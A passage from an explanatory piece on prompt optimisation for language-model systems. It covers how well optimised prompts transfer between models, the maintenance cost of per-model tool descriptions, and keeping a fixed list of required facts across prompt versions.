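Other studies have tested that, with mixed results. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimised on one model improved all seven others, but the prompt that most improved the model it was optimised on made five of the other seven worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using a prompt optimised on another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. Developing a prompt on a smaller model doesn't guarantee that it will work on other models either. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts on six models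 and found no steady relationship between a model's size and how well its prompts worked on the others.

Separate prompts make sense when a system uses a few known models for a long time and the developer has enough labelled cases to optimise each prompt. They are harder to maintain: with three models and 40 tools, a firm must keep 120 descriptions correct, and a change to the calendar tool means editing three of them. If the harness can switch models mid-conversation, it also has to switch prompts, and the new model runs on a context written for the old one.

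As a compromise, the developer can keep one list of facts that every version must contain, such as date formats, limits and prohibitions, and let the optimiser vary the rest. This is similar to Amazon's division between meaning and structure. The developer should check each new version against the list, because an optimiser may drop facts that its model can infer.
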